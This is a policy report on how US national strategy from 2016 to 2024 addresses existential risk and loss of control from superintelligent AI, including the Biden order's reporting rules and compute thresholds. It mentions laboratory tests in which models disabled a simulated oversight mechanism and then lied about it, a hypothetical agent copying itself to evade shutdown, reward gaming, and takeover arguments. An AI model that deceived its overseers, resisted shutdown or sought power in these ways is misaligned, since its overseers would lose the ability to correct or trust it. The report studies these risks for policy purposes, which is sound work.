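# Existential risk from superintelligent AI in the national strategies of the United States and Japan

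## What existential risk from AI means, and how to tell whether a government gives it priority

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Before advanced AI existed, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, all raised the possibility of humans losing control of machines. For decades, the risk was discussed mostly by philosophers and a few computer scientists. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called an international summit on the subject, and since then governments have had to take some position on it, even if they do so only by omitting it from their plans.

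Most of the companies that build the most capable AI are American, so US rules apply to them directly. Japan builds fewer systems at that level but has worked to shape international principles. Both countries have national AI strategies, but it is hard to tell whether either government gives existential risk priority. Officials use the same few terms for quite different things, and the statements in a strategy vary widely in how much they commit a government to do, if anything.

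### The basic terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A system that outdid the best virologists, lawyers, programmers and military planners at their own work would qualify, but an unbeatable chess program would not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats the subject as a matter of national security, defines the term in almost the same way.

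American lawmakers have set a lower threshold for superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, requires that the AI match or exceed human performance across most domains and be able to work alone for long stretches. It adds that the AI might be able to change itself in ways that get round human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would count any system that matches people across "a broad range" of tasks, and also any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A politician who warns that superintelligence is close and a researcher who calls it distant may therefore mean different things by the word and not disagree at all. In September 2026 the US government also told its agencies to use "Super Intelligence"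 as the name for AI of any kind. The quotation marks and capitals distinguish that usage from the technical one.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines *existential risk* widely, as a threat of either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. This would include a future in which machines kept a few million people alive but never again let them decide anything important. The U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes, has used a narrower definition since 2022 that covers only the potential for human extinction and so would exclude that future. The wide definition is better for reading AI policy, because permanent loss of control is one of the outcomes people fear.

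A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of mass death or damage on a national or global scale, short of extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be an example. Bostrom uses a thought experiment from Derek Parfit to explain why someone might distinguish catastrophic from existential risk. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but Parfit disagreed because only the second war destroys all the generations that might have followed. A government can worry about both kinds of risk without accepting Parfit's ranking.

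*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent that runs a company's servers might copy itself elsewhere when engineers try to switch it off, so that they never find all the copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses a stricter definition, in which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Even loss of control in this stricter sense need not lead to extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and adds that the results would vary in severity, from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

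Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, define a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly, to include any case in which a system deviates from rules that its designers or operators set. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that swears after its developer has forbidden swearing. Finding the phrase in an official text is therefore weak evidence of concern about extinction, and the definitions clause always needs checking.

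A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at a given time, so last year's frontier model may not be one today. The newest flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic normally qualifies, but a program that only reads number plates does not, however well it reads them. Lawmakers often use a measure of computing power instead, because "highest ability" is awkward to write into law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, applies to systems whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

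### The argument that superintelligent AI could end humanity

The best-known careful version comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it in order to criticise it. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will become feasible to build powerful AI agents, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive. Some of the unsafe ones will then seek power over humans, on a scale that ends in the full disempowerment of humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. Three steps do most of the work. ("Goal" in what follows means whatever outcome a system's behaviour steers towards. It implies nothing about consciousness.)

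**Systems come to pursue goals nobody intended.** Developers cannot write down everything people care about, so they reward something measurable instead. In one simulated garden, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

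Thorstad accepts all this but doubts that it scales. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would also have an unintended goal, but it wouldn't be a threat. The argument requires a system that cares more about its goals than about avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, and toy agents are poor evidence for that. Language models also understand instructions far better than toy agents do. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible reasons. That test seems rather weak, because a good answer in conversation is much better evidence of what a model can explain than of what it would do over weeks of unsupervised work. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback that trains them.

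**They gain the ability and inclination to resist correction.** Staying on, gathering resources and avoiding interference help a system achieve almost any goal, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. When told in laboratory tests to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

The philosophical dispute is sharpest over whether agents will pursue power because it is useful to them. Its usefulness does not imply that they will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering everyone. Thorstad points out that money would help most people with most of their aims, but few of them rob banks. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved theorems in which most possible goals favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that "power" in those theorems only means being well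 placed to achieve one's goals, which might be something harmless like saving the whales, and that counting possible goals reveals little about which ones training will produce.

Others think these criticisms do not refute the argument. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) doubts the objection that a moderate amount of power would be enough for most purposes, and concludes that the argument is credible but not established. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), critics such as Thorstad have found a lack of support for the claim but have not shown it to be false.

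Experiments have not settled the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including deception, self-preservation and self-copying, and gives an overall grade of "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and the paper warns against reading it as a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade is of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

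*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, describes the usual argument that superintelligent AI would outmatch human defences. The argument is that once AI is far more intelligent than people, it can model, predict and exploit them, and they can neither control it nor bargain with it. Sceptics answer that AI will never become so capable, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour early. A more practical objection is that even a very capable AI needs access to act, and people decide which systems may run code, move money or connect to a power grid. These restrictions are hard to rely on because companies and states compete, and restrictions cost them money and slow them down.

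Each of the three steps depends on the ones before it, so the doubts compound. If each step had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the conclusion would have a one in eight chance of being true. These numbers are only illustrative, and expert forecasts differ enormously. But dismissing the danger requires great confidence that at least one step fails, and the published objections do not seem to justify that. Rose Hadshar, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

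### Misuse and rivalry are different dangers

Governments often put three threats under one heading. Hendrycks and colleagues separate them as rogue actors, rival states and uncontrolled AI. When a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, or a rival state uses AI to gain military superiority, the AI does what its user wants and the danger comes from the user. Loss of control is the only one of the three threats in which nobody wants the result.

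These risks need different remedies. Screening users and training models to refuse harmful requests work against terrorists, and export controls on advanced chips may slow a rival, but neither approach lets the owners of a superintelligent system control it. A remedy for one risk can also worsen another. A state that hurries to stay ahead of a rival has less time to check that it can control what it builds, and making an AI obey its users also makes it obey malicious ones.

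The Hawley-Blumenthal bill groups existential risk with other AI risks. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, weaponisation by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets. A law can reasonably cover all of these, but a government could spend heavily on "AI risk" in this sense and spend nothing on existential risk.

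### Which documents make national strategy, and how strongly they bind

In the United States, the strongest instrument is a statute, which Congress passes and a president cannot repeal alone. A bill has no legal force until it becomes a statute. Statutes can require action as well as forbid it. For example, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and requires the Secretary to report to Congress every ten years. Its examples of such risks include emerging technologies in general but do not name AI.

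Presidents mostly act through executive orders. These have the force of law only if they rest on a power the president already holds, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains, and they last until a president, Congress or the courts undo them, which can happen quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes an order requiring contractors to tell their employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush issued it, Bill Clinton revoked it, George W. Bush restored the requirement, and Barack Obama revoked it again.

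Security memoranda, like executive orders, are presidential directives. Congressional Research Service analysts see the difference between the two as more one of form than of substance. However, the government must publish executive orders, while a president can leave many memoranda unpublished, so outsiders may not see the whole strategy. An action plan, which lists what an administration intends to do, is weaker than either because it binds an agency only once an order, a budget or a contract rule puts it into effect.

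In Japan, the government can impose legal duties on private companies only with the backing of a statute passed by the Diet, the national parliament. A cabinet decision commits the whole government and directs the ministries, but on its own it creates no penalties for companies, and a later cabinet can replace it. The AI Basic Plan is slightly stronger than an ordinary cabinet decision because Japan's 2025 AI law requires the government to have such a plan. Guidelines, the weakest of the three, tell companies what a ministry expects. A company that ignores one breaks no law, though it may well comply to stay on good terms with the ministry.

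A document's legal rank is only a rough guide to how much priority a government gives the risk, because a statute can contain only aspirations, while an executive order can give a named official a 90-day deadline.

### The five questions

Because both words and legal form can mislead, the same test applies to every case:

1. **What danger do officials name?** Extinction, loss of control, misuse, a rival's superiority, or just "risks"?
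2. **When do they expect it?** This includes whether they think it calls for action now.
3. **Whom do they assign to it?** An office or a named official counts. "The government" does not.
4. **What do they make compulsory?** A duty to test a model before release is compulsory if somebody can enforce it. An invitation to test is not.
5. **What yields when safety and speed conflict?** Nearly every government wants both, so priority only becomes visible when one of them costs something, such as a delayed release or a lost sale.

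The second question needs some care, because "near-term" can refer to when a risk is expected or to whether a government is ready to act on it. A city may start building a barrier now against a flood it expects once in a century. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but that present decisions would shape whether later systems did. Participants at a Washington meeting in September 2025 went further. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they broadly agreed that uncertainty about dates strengthens the case for early planning, and favoured "no-regrets" measures that would be worth having on any timetable. Conversely, a minister may announce that superintelligence is three years away but prepare nothing for it. *Artificial Intelligence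 and Global Risk*, from the same organisation, suggests that policymakers ask whether the evidence they are waiting for will arrive while they can still act.

To illustrate the scoring, suppose a ministry publishes a sixty-one-page National AI Vision. One page warns that highly advanced AI may one day escape human control and threaten the survival of humanity, and promises that the government will follow developments closely. The other sixty pages concern data centres, skills and exports. The Vision does very well on the first of the five questions, since few official documents are so frank, but it does not do well on the other four. It gives no date more specific than "one day" and no plan to act. It gives nobody the job of following developments and requires nothing of companies. It also doesn't mention the conflict between safety and speed, while the budget goes to speed.

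Now suppose the same ministry issues another document that doesn't mention extinction. In it, officials order a named agency to start testing every frontier model this year for the ability to evade shutdown, require companies to comply, and let the agency hold back the release of any model that fails. This document is weaker on the first question and gives no date for the danger on the second, but it gives the danger more priority than the other document does, because it requires action now and allows that action to delay a release.

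## The United States, 2016 to 2022: a distant concern

The US government took a position on superintelligence in October 2016, well before most governments had considered the subject. Officials in the Obama White House accepted that superintelligence might end humanity, but thought it was decades away and should hardly affect policy in the meantime.

### The White House report of 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, announced four workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. Many of the speakers wanted to put short-term problems first, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that there was plenty of time to deal with more general systems later.

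The White House published its conclusions that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A short passage in it discusses "general AI", a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to control superintelligence, had sent in a submission, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the passage.

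The White House committee behind the report agreed with most experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. It described how such a system might design a better one, and so on, until humans could no longer understand or control the machines and, at worst, went extinct. Few official documents of the time were so frank, but the committee concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) highlighted that conclusion.

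The committee reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities.

People who worried about superintelligence disagreed about the White House's position. MIRI called the result "very promising", largely because the White House had acknowledged the discussion and backed long-term research. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2016) complained that the White House had repeated a comparison between AI and advances in mobile computing. He thought the emergence of the human brain was a better comparison, and suspected that officials were deliberately understating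 AI's impact to avoid alarming the public.

### Does work on present problems prepare for superintelligence?

Research on present-day safety problems also addresses existential risk to some extent. The simulated gardener that put a bucket over its head was a present-day problem, but learning to prevent such tricks would also have weakened one step in the argument for existential risk. Even the Future of Life Institute thought that some of the short-term issues discussed at the workshops would need solving for general AI too. In 2016 nobody knew what a general system would look like, so it made sense to start with existing systems.

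But "almost exactly the same policies" is a much stronger claim. Some measures are justified only if the long-term fears are. A government that took those fears seriously might fund research on systems that resist being switched off, or begin negotiating limits on the largest training runs, while a government that thought them baseless would do neither. Correcting a face-recognition program that misidentifies people with dark skin is worthwhile on either view, but nobody would learn from it how to stop a system that plans ways to evade its operators' control.

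The two views also call for different amounts of the same policy, just as a town that expects a hurricane should build much bigger drains than one that doesn't. The committee partly conceded this when it recommended research on long-term capabilities, because the case for that research is much stronger if the fears are justified.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the forecast that general AI was decades away. If that was right, officials could begin with present problems and adjust later. The White House made some allowance for error by having a new subcommittee monitor AI's progress towards milestones. This was sensible, but the White House did not commit anyone to changing policy if AI reached one. The committee was reasonable to begin with present problems, but it made a rather poor case for leaving superintelligence out of current policy.

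### The National Security Commission on AI

The next large official study, by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), had a different purpose. Congress created the commission through the 2019 defence authorisation law. NSCAI's *The Final Report* quotes its mandate to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. The chair was Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

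The National Security Commission on AI delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021 and put competition with China first. It warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* lists the strategy's two pillars as defending America in the AI era and winning the technology competition. Schmidt told reporters that "to win in AI" the country needed more money, more talent and stronger leadership, according to VentureBeat.

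General AI and loss of control appear in neither pillar of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) and in none of its sixteen chapter titles. The first chapters cover emerging threats, the foundations of future defence, and warfare. The titles are only a rough guide to what the 756 pages contain, but they indicate fairly well what the commissioners most wanted Congress to notice. The commission had also heard from groups with other priorities, including the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two research groups concerned with AI safety and catastrophic risk. In October 2020 these three sent a joint comment, which agreed that AI might transform national security.

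The commission took failures of AI seriously. One chapter of its report is about "justified confidence", meaning good grounds for trusting a system before relying on it. Another deals with autonomous weapons. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) highlights the danger that military AI could escalate a conflict. The commissioners wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

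This concern about control differs somewhat from the one about superintelligence. The autonomous weapons of two countries might all work as designed and still start a war that neither government wanted, because they react to each other faster than commanders can intervene. In the superintelligence scenario, the system itself works against the people trying to stop it. A promise about nuclear launches would help with both problems, but only a little with the second. The commission also wanted intelligence agencies to fully automate many tasks by 2030, which would remove some of the human checks that sceptics of an AI takeover rely on.

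### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress wrote existential risk into federal law in December 2022, when it added the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act to its annual defence authorisation law. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had proposed the act.

The extinction-only definition of existential risk in the U.S. Code comes from the Act. The Act defines global catastrophic risk more loosely, as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and specifies no number of deaths. Its definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" sets a still lower threshold and includes threats that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. A long collapse of the power grid might qualify even if civilisation was in no danger. The Act covers AI only through the phrase "emerging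 technologies".

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate the assessment with senior representatives of other officials, including the president's national security adviser and the head of NASA. The Act gave them until 23 December 2023 to submit the first report to Congress, with a new one due every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also include a forecast of whether that risk will change significantly in the next ten years.

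An earlier version of the bill, which went before Congress in June 2022, would have had the president make the assessment with the help of an interagency committee. The president would also have had to develop a strategy, according to the summary of a Congressional Budget Office analysis in LegiStorm's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Congress instead gave both jobs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the final text grants the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The Secretary can ask the Pentagon or the Commerce Department for help but, unlike the president, cannot order them to provide it.

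The Act requires a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, which Homeland Security must add as an annex to the government's emergency plans. Planners must assume that infrastructure is down, state governments are barely working and the armed forces are too busy to help much. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise within a year, and the Secretary must report the results to Congress.

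Such a plan could save many lives after a pandemic or a nuclear war, but relief supplies would be no use after human extinction and would not restore control over an AI system. The Act doesn't require anyone to prevent a catastrophe, and it places no duties on AI developers.

### What the RAND assessment found

Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy institute, runs for the department. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the Act's deadline. Willis and colleagues present the report as material to inform FEMA's response and say that it does not necessarily reflect official opinion or policy, although Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, treated it as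 the department's own publication.

The department asked the researchers to assess six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI was on the list because officials chose to interpret "emerging technologies" as AI. The researchers searched databases of unclassified studies and asked the same questions about each hazard, including what causes it, what it could do and how good the evidence is.

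They decided not to make probabilities their main result. They thought the evidence on new risks such as AI was too sparse to support a reliable number, even one based on expert opinion, and that the six hazards arise from such different processes that a single scale would hide more than it revealed. The Act had asked for an estimate of the total risk, but they mainly gave Congress its direction, saying that overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising for another decade.

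Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical force of its own, but a malicious person could use it to design a pathogen, or it could fail inside a system that people depend on. For example, nuclear warning software might report missiles that do not exist and lead a president to retaliate.

The chapter has two paragraphs on AI taking over humanity. The researchers call the likelihood of this over the course of a century unknowable, but find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They describe such scenarios as thought exercises.

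That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The researchers write in the same chapter that there is little evidence of any kind about the likelihood of AI catastrophe, so evidence for takeover would probably be lacking whether or not the danger was real. They warn elsewhere against mistaking low confidence for low probability, and that warning applies here. To support the 30-year claim, they cite an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models really acquire new abilities suddenly. Neither has much to do with whether an AI system could take power by 2054.

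The assessment also reports contrary survey results. In 2022, the median estimate among 559 machine-learning researchers was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, up from 2% in a similar 2019 survey. In another study, 80 participants, many with a background in existential risk, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. The assessment's figure for supervolcanoes implies a less than 0.2% chance of a supereruption by then. Because the AI estimate comes from opinion and the supereruption estimate from geology, they are a poor basis for ranking the two hazards, but a 5% estimate from informed people seems a good reason to prepare.

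The assessment is also inconsistent about the trend. Its summary says changes in AI risk are too uncertain to determine, but a table in the last chapter lists the risk as increasing.

Willis and colleagues list possible remedies, including a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist, continued human oversight in high-risk fields, and the ability to withdraw a system that goes wrong. For recovery after an AI catastrophe, they write "not applicable", because it is so unclear how one could happen. This is awkward because recovery is the one thing the Act requires a strategy for. It also fits badly with their view of AI as an amplifier. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, recovery would require the same hospitals and food stores as any other pandemic.

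They recommend more federally funded research, and plans for each risk once there is enough evidence to assess it. For AI, that could mean waiting until it is too late to plan, though they also advise governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

No plan, exercise or budget for AI can be confidently traced to the assessment, though some may exist, since emergency planning attracts little publicity. PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required* shows that the duty to report was still in force in September 2026, and the next report is due by December 2033. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 dealt with AI risk separately. RAND returned to the subject in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), which asked 24 experts how to prevent AI catastrophes and counted loss of human control among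 the growing concerns.

### The five questions

The White House committee discussed extinction the most openly but recommended the least action. The Act is the only one of these measures with legal force, and it doesn't mention AI. None of these measures could have delayed the release of an AI model, so officials never had to choose between safety and speed in a particular case.

| | White House report, 2016 | NSCAI, 2021 | The Act, 2022, and RAND's assessment, 2024 |
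| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Danger named** | Superintelligence beyond human control; extinction at worst | Chiefly China's lead in AI; also escalation in war | In the Act, extinction and global catastrophe from many causes; in the assessment, mainly AI that worsens other dangers |
| **When** | General AI at least decades away | China ahead within a decade; no date for loss of control among the main priorities | No compelling evidence of an AI takeover within 30 years |
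| **Who is responsible** | A subcommittee, for monitoring milestones | No office for loss of control among the main priorities | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, for assessment and relief planning |
| **What is compulsory** | Nothing | Nothing; the commission could only recommend | Reports, a relief strategy and an exercise, all for officials; nothing for AI companies |
| **What yields** | Long-term concerns, to current policy | No explicit rule, but winning the competition comes first | Not addressed |

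## The Biden order of 2023 and the first federal rules on loss of control

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022 placed no duties on the companies that build AI, but President Biden did so by executive order ten months later. The order could cover a model that was able to evade human control, among other abilities, so these were the first federal rules to deal directly with loss of control. They required only reports and lasted less than fifteen months.

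### From a warning to an order

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", like preventing nuclear war and pandemics. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; no leader of Meta signed.

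The statement contains no argument, date or policy, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. Like the surveys that RAND's researchers later collected, it is evidence of what informed people feared, and only weak evidence that they were right. But it made extinction harder for officials to dismiss as a worry of people who don't understand the technology. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued that it was "not too early" to set up institutions to deal with the risk, whereas the White House committee of 2016 had thought the subject should hardly affect policy.

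Biden and Vice President Harris had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earlier that month. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, as Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) recounts. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed in September.

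The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would allow anyone who stole them to run the model. Other promises covered labelling AI-generated content and research on bias and privacy. The White House had consulted twenty other governments, including Japan's, and called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

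Nobody could enforce the commitments. The White House's September summary gives biosecurity and cybersecurity risks as its examples of what the testing should guard against, and doesn't mention loss of control. Four months after the heads of three leading AI companies had warned of extinction, the government still described the problem mostly as misuse.

### Which models the order covered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It has eight guiding principles, and only the first is about safety and security. The others are about competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad.

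The rules for developers depend on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

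The order gives three examples of how a model could pose such a risk. It could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to build. It could automatically find and exploit software flaws across many targets. Or it could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

This third clause covers what a model is able to do, so a model that could deceive its overseers would count even if it had never tried to. This is sensible for a reporting rule, because a company can measure a model's abilities much more easily than it can establish what the model would do in untested situations. A model with safeguards also counts, which is sensible because users can sometimes remove them.

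The clause covers only some kinds of loss of control. Suppose an AI system ran a country's power grid, and engineers knew it was misbehaving but could not switch it off without blacking out every hospital. That case would fall outside the clause because it involves no deception, though it might still meet the definition, since the three capabilities listed there are only examples. The clause is still much more precise than the later Hawley-Blumenthal definition.

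### The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Nobody can be sure that a model meets a definition based on dangerous abilities until the model has been built and tested. Computing power is easier to use as a criterion because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary set them, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

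A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which accounts for two of the six operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

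6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>

That is just over the threshold. A model half the size trained on twice as much text would need as many operations, so a developer could not avoid the rule by training a smaller model for longer. But a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs only about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. It has the "tens of billions of parameters" in the definition, but its developer would have had nothing to report under the interim rule, regardless of what the model could do.

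The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in one data centre. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days. Real training is slower, but even at a third of that speed it would take only five weeks. Officials would therefore have known about most of the places where a company could quickly train a reportable model, even if the company had not announced a plan to train one.

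For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Loss of control had no threshold of its own, partly because biological data are easy to recognise, while nobody knew what kind of training would make a model good at evading its overseers. Still, the difference shows that officials felt able to write a specific rule for biological danger but not for loss of control.

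Computing power is a rough guide to danger, and it gets rougher over time as better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to relying on computing thresholds. The objection would be stronger if crossing the threshold had led to a ban, but it led only to a report, so catching a few harmless models would have done little damage. Missing a dangerous model was the more serious problem, and the order addressed it by letting the Secretary revise the threshold.

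### What companies had to report, and why they had to

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from the companies. They had to describe:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how those were protected;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives;
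- any large computing cluster, including where it was and how powerful.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last category is close to the scenario in which an AI agent copies itself elsewhere to avoid being switched off. But a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results on it to hand over during this period.

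Biden's authority over the companies came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct parts of industry for national defence. The order describes the companies' reports as a way to "ensure and verify" a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI, including for defence and critical infrastructure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added AI to the Commerce Department's existing regulations for industrial base surveys.

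That legal basis helps explain why the order was so limited. Officials can use a survey to learn who makes what and how securely, but not to license a product or keep it off the market. If a company had reported that its new model could copy itself and hide from its operators, the Secretary could not have used the reporting rule to stop the release.

The permanent system was also slow to come, and Commerce did not propose it until September 2024. Developers above the threshold would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answer further questions, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The proposal kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) shows that the rule was still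 a proposal in mid-November, when Biden had about two months left in office.

### The US AI Safety Institute

In the week of the order, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the British summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, her department announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST (Department of Commerce, 2023). The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them, give researchers places to study new risks, and work with its British counterpart.

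The U.S. AI Safety Institute gave the government an office to which it could assign work on loss of control. In 2016 it had only a subcommittee to watch for AI milestones. But the institute had no power to demand a model from a company. It got access to models through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced. Companies therefore had to tell Commerce about their own tests, but could choose whether to let Commerce's experts run any.

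### The security memorandum of October 2024

Order 14110 had also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, and Biden issued it on 24 October 2024. The White House made the institute the main point of contact for developers and told it to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and "subject to private sector cooperation". The testers were to find out whether the models could:

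- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

The last two are the most relevant to superintelligence. An AI that can act maliciously without human direction has one of the abilities needed for loss of control, and an AI that builds other dangerous AIs could make the problem grow faster than people can respond. The White House committee of 2016 had treated AI that designs better AI as a distant possibility, but eight years later officials wanted to test for an early form of it within six months.

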